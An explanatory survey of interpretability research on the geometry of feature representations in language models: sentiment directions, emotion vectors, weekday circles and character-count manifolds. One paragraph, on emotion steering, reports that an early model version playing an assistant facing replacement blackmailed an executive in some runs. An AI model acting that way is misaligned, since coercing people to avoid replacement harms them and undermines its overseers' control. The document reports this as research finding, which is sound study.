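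The model relies more on punctuation as the text gets longer. In stories such as "John loves parties… Mark hates parties… John feels very", the researchers patched either the opinion phrases or the full stops that follow them. With no filler text, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases. With 22 tokens (words or pieces of words) of irrelevant text about hats and bicycles added, it had 1.15 times the effect. A transformer can store a summary of the sentiment at a punctuation mark and retrieve it later, while an LSTM has to carry its estimate forward through every character.

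Unlike a fixed word embedding, the projection also changes with context. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I don't like you", the words "fail" and "doubt" start on the negative side in the first layers of GPT-2 and move to the positive side in later ones, while "like" moves the other way. Across 27 such examples, the sign of the projection at the negated word flipped between the first and tenth layers in 78 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the method used to find the direction.

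### A few neurons can write to a direction

A direction that isn't aligned with any coordinate of the residual stream can still depend on a few neurons in the feed-forward layers. When one of these neurons is active, it adds a multiple of its list of output weights to the residual stream. If the sentiment direction is (0.6, 0.8), a single neuron with those output weights can move the vector along it, although neither coordinate is a sentiment neuron.

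Tigges and colleagues compared the output weights of GPT-2's neurons with the sentiment direction. Most were only weakly aligned with it, but a few were much more closely aligned. One was active on "hesitate" after a negation, as in "I would not hesitate". Another was active on negative words after "didn't" or "doesn't", and a third on "but" after "not bad". Such neurons could well be what flips the projection, though the researchers present them as anecdotal examples.

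In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that produce emotion in LLaMA-3.2-3B. They prompted the model to respond to everyday events with anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust. In each layer, they averaged the activations for each emotion across events and subtracted what the six had in common, which gave them a direction for each emotion. Adding these directions to ten middle layers produced the intended emotion in 91 percent of responses, with no emotional instruction in the prompt.

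Wang and colleagues then ranked the neurons in each layer by how far each one moved the activation along the emotion's direction, and set the top ones to zero. Zeroing two or four neurons per layer sharply reduced the total projection onto the direction, but zeroing more, up to 128, hardly changed it further. They conclude that "only a few neurons dominate emotion expression".

The "few" neurons are two to four in each of the model's 28 layers, or 56 to 112 in total. The measure is nearly circular, because the researchers chose neurons that raise the projection and then checked whether the projection fell without them. The plateau is more informative because it suggests that the thousands of other neurons contribute little. Attention heads showed the same pattern. However, Wang and colleagues mention an earlier study in which masking "emotion neurons" produced inconsistent or trivial changes,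 so whether the effect is concentrated in a few neurons may depend on how researchers choose them.

### From sentiment to 171 emotions

A single direction suits film reviews because they are labelled only positive or negative. Emotions differ in more than one way. For example, anger and sadness are both unpleasant, but anger is usually more intense. Psychologists often describe emotions with two dimensions: valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which runs from calm to intense. Sentiment corresponds roughly to valence.

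In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) extracted vectors for 171 emotion words from the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, in which a character feels that emotion. They then ran the stories back through the model and averaged the residual stream over each one, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear.

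To get the vector for "afraid", the researchers averaged the activations over all the "afraid" stories and subtracted the average over all 171 emotions, which removes what the stories have in common. The topics were the same for every emotion, so they largely cancel too. The researchers then computed the principal components that explain half of the variance in activations on emotionally neutral texts. They removed these components from every emotion vector to reduce the influence of features that vary in any text.

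The first principal component of the 171 vectors accounted for 26 percent of their variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. For the 45 emotions that also appear in an earlier study of human ratings, positions on this component correlated with rated valence (r = 0.81). The second component accounted for 15 percent of the variance and correlated with rated arousal (r = 0.66). Serene and reflective emotions were at one end of it, and angry and playful ones were at the other.

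Sentiment is the first component of this larger space, but it explains only about a quarter of the variance among the emotion vectors. The first two components together explain 41 percent, and the rest is spread over many others. This is consistent with the results of Tigges and colleagues, because their reviews differed in whether the opinion was good or bad, and a test with only those two labels can't reveal a difference between anger and sadness.

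The emotion vectors also affect what the model does. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of 64 activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. In another test, an early version of the model played an assistant that learns it will be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The model blackmailed the executive in 22 percent of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector made blackmail more common, and adding "calm" made it rarer.

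Negation affects these emotion vectors a little differently than it affects the sentiment direction. When a user writes that they are *not* feeling some emotion, the projection onto that emotion's vector starts high in the early layers and drops to nearly zero in the later ones, but doesn't reverse. That makes sense, because "not good" usually means bad, whereas someone who isn't afraid could be feeling almost anything else.

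Even a single emotion can have more than one direction. Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which the two speakers had different emotions, and computed separate vectors for the current speaker's emotion and the other person's. The two vectors for the same emotion were nearly perpendicular, so a probe for the current speaker's happiness could almost entirely miss the model's representation of the other person's happiness. However, the emotions were arranged relative to each other in almost the same way in both sets of vectors.

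### A circle or a V?

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, found that emotions form a circle in the plane of valence and arousal, as they do in a well-known psychological model. They studied Llama 3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. For each of 27 emotions, they averaged a model's activations over Reddit comments that people had labelled with that emotion, then subtracted the average for neutral comments.

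In Llama, the first principal component alone correlated with valence at up to 0.89, but no single component correlated with arousal above 0.54. Sun and colleagues therefore asked the model to rate the valence and arousal of each emotion word, and used regression to find the combinations of components that best matched its ratings. This raised the correlations to 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, but high correlations are easy to reach when fitting only 27 emotions. In a separate test on 44,728 words that people had rated, the correlations were 0.71 for valence and only 0.23 for arousal. They suggest that arousal depends on context, which isolated words don't provide.

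Circularity is measured here as the emotions' average distance from the centre divided by the standard deviation of those distances. The ratio would be infinite for a perfect circle, where the standard deviation is zero, and about 2.8 for points spread evenly over a filled disc. The best layers scored 4.08 in Llama, 3.13 in Qwen3-8B and 2.76 in Qwen3-14B. This is some evidence of a ring in Llama, but in Qwen3-14B, the largest model, the emotions could just as well fill the whole disc.

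Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, used the same collection of Reddit comments to map emotions in the activations of Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. They trained a classifier to separate each pair of emotions and treated its accuracy as the distance between the two. The resulting map was V-shaped, with neutral comments at the point, positive emotions along one arm and negative emotions along the other. The V arises because strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant emotions both tend to be intense. Tigges and colleagues described a similar arrangement in a plane, where positive and negative words differ from neutral ones along one axis and from each other along the other.

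A V shape is hard to represent on a single straight line because its two arms can overlap when projected onto it. Choi and Weber compared ordinary maps with maps from Isomap, which measures distance in short steps between neighbours and can therefore follow a bend. In one dimension, Isomap was clearly better at preserving which emotions were neighbours, apparently because it unrolled the V into a line. With two or more dimensions, it made almost no difference. They conclude that the curvature is real but modest, and that straight-line distances remain adequate for most analyses.

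They also found that the variance was spread over many dimensions, about 17 in Gemma and 9 to 14 in Mistral. These numbers are probably too high, because the distances between emotions are classifier accuracies, which can't rise above 100 percent however far apart two emotions are. Gemma's classifiers were right more than 90 percent of the time on average, so most of the distances were bunched near the top of the scale. If all the distances were equal, the variance would be spread evenly over 19 dimensions, the most that the 20 emotions used for Gemma can span.

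The difference between the circle and the V is probably due in part to method. Sun and colleagues chose their axes to match valence and arousal ratings, while Choi and Weber derived their map from the distances. The two studies also examined different models, which may explain some of the difference.

### How much comes from the words and the stories?

Principal components depend on which emotions a researcher includes. Suppose a model places "happy" at (1, 0), "sad" at (−1, 0), "excited" at (0, 1) and "calm" at (0, −1). The two coordinates have equal variance. If we add two synonyms for "happy" and two for "sad" at the same points, the first coordinate accounts for 75 percent of the variance, although the model has not changed. The list of 171 emotions includes many near-synonyms, such as "afraid", "scared", "frightened" and "terrified", so the figures of 26 and 15 percent depend on the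 list as well as the model.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) is the most careful check. Hollowell had Claude write 205,200 new stories from the same instructions and gave them to Gemma-2-27B, a model trained only to predict text. The first two components accounted for 26.7 and 13.4 percent of the variance, close to Anthropic's figures, and correlated with valence at 0.72 and arousal at 0.67.

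But when Hollowell recomputed the components from only the 45 emotions with human ratings, arousal no longer lined up with the second component. Arousal also lined up reliably only in the later layers. Hollowell therefore counts valence as replicated but not arousal, which seems right, although the correlation for arousal almost exactly matches the original.

The word list also explains why more of the emotions fell on the unpleasant side in Gemma. Human ratings of the same words predicted that 101 of 161 would be on that side, and 88 were.

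The geometry might also come from the stories' vocabulary rather than from anything the model computes. Sofroniew and colleagues call the geometry unsurprising and expect that a simple embedding of the stories, or even of the emotion words, would show something similar. Hollowell tested this by averaging Gemma's input embeddings, the fixed word vectors it uses before any layer runs, over the same stories. The correlation with valence was 0.48, and the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine of 0.96. The correlation with arousal was only 0.18, compared with 0.67 in the later layer. Much of the valence axis is therefore available from word choice alone, but most of the arousal axis comes from the model's layers.

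Hollowell also found that emotion vectors with similar directions tend to have high projections on the same words of ordinary text. The correlation between the two kinds of similarity is 0.907, and Hollowell takes this as a sign that the geometry isn't an artefact of Claude's stories. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the agreement follows from the fact that projections onto two nearly parallel vectors rise and fall together on almost any text.

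*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters which model writes the stories. Two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each wrote a set of stories, and each model then processed both sets. The table compares these models' best layers with the single layers that the other two studies analysed. The studies used different sets of human ratings, so small differences between their results mean little.

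| Model under study | Author of the stories | Valence, first component | Arousal, second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Claude | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Apertus-8B | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.17 |

Valence hardly depends on which model wrote the stories. It also appears with human-written Reddit comments, so it can't be an artefact of machine-written fiction. Arousal depends more on which model wrote the stories than on which model is being tested. Switching from Apertus's stories to Gemma's nearly doubled the correlation in Gemma-4-E4B and more than doubled it in Apertus-8B. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity, but they haven't tested this.

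The valence axis also changes from layer to layer. In Gemma-4-E4B, with Apertus's stories, the first component's correlation with valence fell nearly to zero by layer 18, but the overall arrangement of the emotions stayed much the same. Valence was presumably still there but no longer lay along the direction of greatest variance. Van der Ben and colleagues also compared the valence directions they had estimated at different layers. In Apertus, with its own stories, no two layers' directions had a cosine above 0.49, and even neighbouring layers in Gemma reached only about 0.55. Some of this difference is probably noise, since they had only nine stories per emotion where Anthropic had 1,200. Even so, a valence direction found at one layer may not work for reading or steering at another.

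## Which concepts need more than one dimension?

Emotions need at least a second dimension because valence alone can't separate anger from sadness. The days of the week also need a second dimension because their order is circular, with Monday following Sunday.

Suppose a network places the days at equal steps around a circle. If Monday is day 0, Tuesday is day 1 and so on, day j is at the point

(cos 2πj/7, sin 2πj/7)

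| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Tuesday and Sunday both have the value 0.62 on the first axis, so that axis alone can't distinguish them. The second coordinate is different for every day, so it identifies the day, but it puts the days in the wrong order, with Thursday, at 0.43, between Monday and Tuesday. No other direction recovers the cycle either. The week returns to its starting point on the circle, so its projection onto any line has to rise for part of the week and fall for the rest.

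Adding a day rotates the point in the plane by about 51.4 degrees. Rotating Saturday's point by two days, or about 102.9 degrees, lands on Monday's. If the days were numbered 0 to 6 along a line, with Monday as 0, Saturday plus two would be 7, and the network would need an extra rule to change 7 into 0.

The word "dimension" can be confusing here. A circle is a one-dimensional curve, because a single angle specifies any point on it, but it needs a two-dimensional plane to hold it. Researchers call a curve or surface a feature manifold when positions on it correspond to values of one concept.

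### When does a feature really have two dimensions?

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles like this in real language models. They first had to define what counts as a two-dimensional feature, since you can pair any two unrelated features and call the result two-dimensional.

They call a feature reducible if you can rotate and shift its space so that it splits into two parts, a and b, in either of two ways. The parts may be statistically independent, which means that

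p(a, b) = p(a) p(b)

The latitude and longitude of place names might be an example. Or the feature may be a mixture, in which some share w of the data has b = 0 and the rest lies elsewhere:

p(a, b) = w p(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p(a, b)

Here δ(b) means that b is exactly zero, and the p(a, b) on the right describes only the remaining data. The paper's example of a mixture is a dog's breed, if each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time. A feature is irreducible if no combination of rotation and shift splits it in either way.

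The two coordinates of the weekday circle depend on each other. If the first is 0.62, the second must be 0.78 or −0.78. But the mixture condition, read literally, makes the circle reducible if each day is a single exact point, because a line through Monday and Tuesday contains two of the seven days and misses the others.

Real activations rarely satisfy either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how nearly each one holds. Their separability index is the number of bits that one coordinate gives about the other, at the rotation that makes this number smallest. Their mixture index is the largest share of the points that fits inside a narrow straight band. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. With the band they used, an evenly covered ring would have a mixture index of about 0.22, and seven equally common points on a circle would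 have an index of 0.29. The weekday feature in GPT-2 had a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.475, so it is less like a clean ring than the plots suggest. Its separability index was still higher than that of typical features, and its mixture index was lower.

Researchers found the weekday circle and others like it with sparse autoencoders. Two directions would be enough to reconstruct the weekday plane, but most days would then need both. An autoencoder tends to learn many directions spread around the plane instead, because this reduces its sparsity penalty, just as learning a separate direction for red circles can.

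Suppose each day of the week has its own learned direction, and the seven directions are evenly spaced around a circle. The directions for neighbouring days then have a cosine of 0.62, while those for Monday and Thursday have a cosine of −0.90. If we link every pair with a cosine above 0.5, each day is linked to the days before and after it, so all seven end up in one group. Engels and colleagues grouped the directions by similarity in this way, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the principal components of the result.

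In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each appeared in order around a circle, as did the days and months in Mistral 7B. When the researchers ranked 1,000 groups from GPT-2 by a combination of the two indices, the days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. The indices rank the circles highly, but they rank many other groups just as highly. The paper says it is unclear whether those groups are multi-dimensional features that nobody has interpreted, or whether few such features exist.

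### Does the model do arithmetic with the circle?

Engels and colleagues gave the models questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Weekday questions right, of 49 | Month questions right, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has both circles but can't do either task. It does about as well as guessing, which would get about 7 of the weekday questions and 12 of the month questions right. A circle in the activations therefore doesn't prove that a model can calculate with it.

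The researchers tested how moving a point on the circle affected Mistral's and Llama's answers. They trained a probe to map the activation at the word "Monday" onto a circle, moved the point to another day's position, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from the other day. When they tried points across the plane, inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answers changed with the angle, as expected if the angle encodes the day.

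The plane from the autoencoder worked nearly as well as the probe's, and it transferred better between layers. At layer 8 of Mistral, the model favoured the new answer by 2.58 logits (the scores that a model turns into probabilities) with the probe's plane and by 2.01 with the autoencoder's. When the researchers applied both planes at layer 6, the autoencoder's still gave 2.32, while the one from the layer 8 probe had essentially no effect.

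*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows that Llama-3.1-8B does calendar arithmetic by ordinary addition rather than by rotating a point around a circle. When asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February.

Their best evidence comes from patching between tasks. When they copied part of the activation from the prompt "6+8=" into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they patched from month questions into ordinary sums, the model produced either the expected total or one exactly 100 too high in over 60 percent of cases, and it never produced a month. Even when the model had answered a month question wrongly, the patch often showed that it had computed the right sum and failed only in converting it to a month.

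The order of the layers supports the same conclusion. The model combines the two inputs at layer 18, at the last word of the prompt, but Feucht and colleagues couldn't reliably find the circle for the answer at that word until layers 22 to 25.

The model does use circles for the addition, but not the calendar's. It stores a number by its position on several circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. On the circle with period 10, 14 is at the same point as 4, so that circle gives the last digit. This may also explain the totals that were too high by 100, since 14 and 114 are at the same point on every circle whose period divides 100. The same 28 neurons at layer 18, about 0.2 percent of those in its feed-forward layer, do most of the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums.

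Engels and colleagues changed the circle at the word that names the starting day, so the results of their interventions still hold. The rest of the model evidently gets the starting day from the circle. Only the further claim, that the model calculates by turning the circle, turned out to be wrong for this version of Llama.

### Independent directions and simplices

When activations vary in several dimensions, the simplest alternative to a circle is a set of independent directions, one for each property. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences that combined 22 clock hours with the seven days, such as "It was 3 pm on Monday". The activations at the day's name varied mainly in three dimensions. The first principal component held the clock time, and the next two held the weekday circle. The leading direction for clock time was almost perpendicular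 to the weekday plane, at 88 degrees. The three dimensions therefore split into a line and a circle that researchers can study separately.

Directions for different concepts can overlap. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, built directions for 32 pairs of opposites, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard. If these directions were perpendicular and equally long, any three components would explain 9.4 percent of their variance. The first three explained over 45 percent in a small Llama model and over 33 percent in a large one. A list of 32 named directions can therefore describe far fewer than 32 independent properties. The overlap also affects behaviour. When the researchers pushed the word "piano" towards "beautiful", the model also became more likely to call it soft.

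Categories with no order have a different shape. In 2024, Kiho Park and colleagues extended their account of two-valued concepts to categories with several members. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) summarises the result as giving each member a vector of fixed length, with the category being the shape that has these vectors as its corners. This shape is usually a simplex, which is a triangle for three members and a tetrahedron for four. A simplex with k corners has k − 1 dimensions.

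Seven unordered categories can all be the same distance apart, at the corners of a regular simplex, but this takes six dimensions. The weekday circle uses only two, and it places days closer together if they are closer in the week. On a circle of radius 1, Monday is 0.87 from Tuesday and 1.95 from Thursday.

Belrose and colleagues removed 17 dimensions for 18 part-of-speech tags, which means that the 18 class averages formed a simplex. This is weak evidence about how a model organises grammar, because 18 random points in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost always form a simplex too. Finding that the corners were equally far apart, or that related categories were closer together, would be more informative. By the definition of Engels and colleagues, a simplex whose members never occur together is a mixture, so it doesn't count as an irreducible feature however many dimensions it has.

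### When size carries the information

In all these cases, the direction of a vector represents what is present, and its length represents how strongly. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes small networks in which length represents something other than strength. The networks read up to nine random symbols, drawn from a set of 30, then had to repeat them in order. Networks of every size did this with 95 to 100 percent accuracy.

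To see how the smallest ones did it, suppose symbol A is the vector (1, 0) and symbol B is (0, 1). The network writes the first symbol at full size, the second at a tenth of that and the third at a hundredth. The sequence A, B, A becomes

(1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) + 0.01 × (1, 0) = (1.01, 0.1)

The first coordinate holds both A's, and no weighted sum of the coordinates gives the third symbol alone. To find it, you first have to identify and subtract the symbols stored at larger scales, which Csordás and colleagues compare to peeling an onion. To change the second symbol from B to A, you add 0.1 × [(1, 0) − (0, 1)], which gives (1.11, 0), the code for A, A, A.

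They tested the idea by editing symbols in the network's memory and checking whether it then repeated the edited sequence. To locate the symbols, they tried three methods, which used a separate linear subspace for each position, a separate linear subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols, and the onion code.

| Units in the network | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Onion code |
|---|---|---|---|
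| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The subspace methods failed completely on the smallest networks. They worked on an equally small control network that didn't feed its own output back in, so small size alone doesn't explain the failure. The smallest networks are a clear counterexample to the claim that networks store everything as directions, but a limited one, because the task is artificial and larger networks gave each position its own subspace. Csordás and colleagues don't show that any large language model uses an onion code.

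### Why a simple count takes up six dimensions

The number of characters in a line of text seems ideal for a single direction, because it goes up from 1 and never loops round. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku uses this count to place line breaks in text with a fixed line width.

A single direction does not fully describe how the model represents the count, although a linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six principal components to capture 95 percent of their variance.

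Both results can be true, because a count can be readable from one direction without being one-dimensional. For example, if the count increases along the wire of a coiled spring, the height of a point gives its count, so a probe along the spring's axis succeeds. But much of the difference between nearby counts is in the winding, which the probe doesn't measure.

The model uses the six-dimensional subspace to predict line breaks. Deleting the subspace made predictions much worse only when the next token was a line break. Replacing its contents with the average for a different count changed where the model broke the line.

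The curve is useful because it lets a layer compare two numbers with a dot product. To notice that a line is nearly full, the model has to compare the current character count with the line width. If it stored both as plain numbers along a single direction and multiplied them, a count of 40 with a width of 45 would give 1,800, while a count of 80 with a width of 150 would give 12,000, although the first line is nearly full and the second has plenty of room. If both are angles on a circle, their dot product is the cosine of the difference between them, so it depends only on the gap. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that rotate one curve relative to the other so that the dot product is large when the gap falls within a certain range. Several heads with different ranges together estimate how many characters remain.

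The next step, checking whether the upcoming word fits, is simpler. The model keeps the number of characters remaining and the length of that word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a weighted sum that counts one positively and the other negatively can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) give a more general reason for representations to curve. Suppose a quantity z runs from 0 to 1, and a later layer must respond only when z is near 0.5. If the network stores z alone, any weighted sum only rises or falls with z. If it stores the curve (z, z²), the weights (1, −1) give z − z², which is 0 at both ends and 0.25 in the middle. Each extra dimension that the curve bends into lets later layers compute more functions of z with a single weighted sum.

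Bending the curve uses up dimensions, which limits how far apart a network can keep the counts. It could give every count its own perpendicular direction, but that would take 150 dimensions for one small job. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a rippled curve is the best way to fit such a representation into a few dimensions. They also found ten autoencoder features spaced along the curve. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider at higher counts. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports similar features in openly available models, with activity that rises and then falls as the count increases, and adds that automatic labels for them often miss their role in counting.

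### Distances along the curve

If a curve represents a concept, distance along the curve should correspond to distance in the concept. Modell and colleagues prove that this follows from a modest assumption, which is that the cosine between the vectors for two nearby values a distance d apart is about 1 − cd², for some constant c. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine, or about 2cd², so the vectors are about √(2c) × d apart. Adding up many small steps shows that length along the curve is proportional to distance in the concept, even if the curve twists.

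They checked this on the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. The order along the curve matched the calendar almost perfectly, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were further apart than earlier ones. They then measured each year by log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 came out. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901, and the correlation with distance along the curve is 0.99. The researchers chose this scale after equal spacing between years had failed to fit, so the result is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. For dates of the year in a text embedding model from OpenAI, the ordinary circular distance worked without adjustment, with a correlation of 0.97. The evidence for colours was weaker.

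Modell and colleagues also looked again at the day and month circles in Mistral. Both circles rise and fall along the third principal component, which a two-dimensional plot doesn't show.

### Why ordinary text produces circles

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* traces circular representations to the text itself. How often two months occur together depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year, and the paper proves that this is enough to produce a circle in a word embedding. A network could also learn circles because they are useful for calculation, but that can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 has circles that it can't calculate with, and Llama calculates without rotating its own circles.

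The four seasons are a simple example of a concept that needs two dimensions. The dot product of two words in an embedding reflects how much more often than chance they occur together. Suppose it has to be 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. The points (1, 0) for winter, (0, 1) for spring, (−1, 0) for summer and (0, −1) for autumn satisfy these conditions. No arrangement on a line can satisfy them, because winter would have to be 1 or −1, and spring would have to be 0 to have a dot product of 0 with winter. Spring's dot product with itself would then be 0 instead of 1.

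With twelve months, the strongest pattern is a pair of waves, a sine and a cosine, that each complete one cycle a year. Together they place the months on a circle. Weaker pairs complete two cycles a year, three cycles and so on. If the association between two words fades exponentially with the time between them, the waves with n cycles have an amplitude proportional to

√(2σ / (1 + π²n²σ²))

where σ says how slowly it fades, on a scale where the year has length 2. The amplitude shrinks as n grows, so a plot of the top two components shows a plain circle, while the faster waves appear as ripples in the remaining dimensions. The same mathematics gives an open, rippled curve for historical years, which have a beginning and an end, and a curved surface for places on a map.

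Like word analogies, the circle is surprisingly robust to missing data. When the researchers deleted every co-occurrence of two months from their Wikipedia statistics, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Words like "ski", "beach" and "hurricane" supply the missing information because they are also more common at certain times of year. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but number words such as "one" and "two" did not help. The researchers had to leave "May" out of this analysis, presumably because it is usually a verb. A language model can use context to determine which "May" is meant, and as it does so from layer to layer, the months become more nearly circular.

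The proof covers word embeddings. For large language models, the evidence is that the shapes found in them closely match the predictions. The paper leaves one kind of structure unexplained, which is how categories fit within larger ones, such as dogs within animals. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) also attributes that structure to which words occur together.

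### Is a curve still linear?

Engels and colleagues first released their paper in May 2024 under a blunter title, *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024). Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, replied that July in the company's *Circuits Updates* (2024), admitting that Anthropic's own definition had conflated the claim that features have one dimension with the claim that they behave linearly. Features behave linearly if they combine by addition and become stronger by scaling. Features represented on a circle can meet both conditions. Tuesday at half strength is (0.31, 0.39), which has the same angle as Tuesday at full strength, and the network can add this vector to whatever else it is storing.

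Olah considers this second claim much more important. If some features have several dimensions, most interpretability methods need only small changes, but if features don't add and scale, researchers have to start again. Engels and colleagues agreed, changed their paper's title, and added a footnote saying that their circles are linear in Olah's sense because they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace.

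You can always write a point on a curve as a sum of directions. Tuesday, for example, is 0.62 times the Monday direction plus 0.78 times a direction at right angles to it. Since this works for any set of points, it can't show that a network is linear. The weaker hypothesis is testable only because it also makes claims about addition and scaling, which can be false. The onion code fails on scaling, because shrinking "A in first place" to a tenth of its size gives "A in second place" instead of a fainter "A in first place".

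Weekdays in Llama pass both tests fairly well. To test addition, Gupta and colleagues took tens of thousands of web page excerpts that end in a weekday and swapped in the other six days. The preceding text mostly shifted all seven days by the same vector, as addition predicts. Across excerpts, the points for a single weekday were scattered by 0.65 times the circle's radius, but by only 0.23 times once the researchers subtracted the shared shift. To test scaling, they used sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". As the two days became equally likely, the point moved towards the centre of the circle by 21 to 27 percent of its radius and kept roughly the angle of one of the two days, so a shorter vector here means a less definite Monday or Tuesday.

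A narrower disagreement remains about whether the circle is one two-dimensional feature or seven one-dimensional features that happen to lie in a plane. Olah suggested looking at the gaps between the days. If the model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence for a continuous feature, because seven separate features would give no reason to expect anything there.

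Engels and colleagues had seen hints of continuity in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" moved towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts in Llama, but clock times moved the point by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Weather phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Pushing the point halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push along the separate direction for early and late changed it by one to two hours. The uncertain sentences didn't fill the gaps between days either.

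This is good evidence for seven separate states, although Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are the kind of concept most likely to look that way, since we have names for the days but not for the points between them. Character counts look more continuous. Two or three of the ten features are active at a time, and their changing strengths trace out the positions in between, so it is hard to treat the ten as separate concepts. Gurnee and colleagues regard the curve and the list of features as two descriptions of the same thing. The curve is simpler if you already know which quantity to look for, but the features are easier to discover without that knowledge.

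Timing within a spoken word is another continuous case. In *Deep Speech Representations Track Word Timing along a Low-Dimensional Circular Trajectory*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) found that activations in ten speech models travel roughly once round a circle during each word. In one of them, HuBERT, the angle closely followed the fraction of the word that had passed (R² = 0.983). These results are averages over many words, which can be misleading. An untrained version of HuBERT also traced a rough loop, perhaps because its activations follow the rise and fall of syllables.

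The researchers therefore tried to find word boundaries by marking one at each completed turn around the circle. With the trained model, this scored 64.3 percent on a measure that penalizes both missed and false boundaries, compared with 43.9 percent for the best earlier method based on jumps between neighbouring moments. The untrained model did poorly. Finding the right plane required examples with known word boundaries. Nobody has yet moved a point around this circle to test whether the model then processes the word differently.

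## What goes wrong when such a concept is treated as one direction?

Two activation vectors that differ only at right angles to a direction have the same projection onto it, however far apart they are. If a concept takes more than one dimension to represent, projecting onto a single direction can therefore give the same value to states that the rest of the network could process differently.

### Different states with the same score

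Tigges and colleagues found a V shape in which positive words lie along x + y and negative words along x − y, where y is the sentiment direction and x measures emotional charge. Suppose a review calls the acting superb and the script dreadful, and the model adds the two contributions. The sum is (x + y) + (x − y) = 2x, so the review's sentiment score, its projection onto y, is 0. A review that only gives the film's running time also scores 0. The two reviews differ along x, but the sentiment score measures only y.

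The gender direction loses distinctions in a similar way. Suppose the first coordinate runs from masculine to feminine, and the second is 1 if the text specifies a gender and 0 if it doesn't. Then "he" is (−1, 1), "she" is (1, 1), a person described as non-binary is (0, 1), and a person whose gender isn't mentioned is (0, 0). The gender direction, she − he, is (2, 0), so the last two people both score 0 on it. If the model represents a group by averaging its members, a group with equal numbers of men and women is also at (0, 1), and the model would need a third coordinate to distinguish the group from the non-binary person.

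More word pairs wouldn't help, because subtracting "he" from "she", or "father" from "mother", removes whatever the two words share, including the fact that each specifies one of two genders. Measures built on the direction also omit this shared information. DirectBias, for example, would give a score of 0 to an occupation that the embedding strongly associates with non-binary people if it leans towards neither "he" nor "she".

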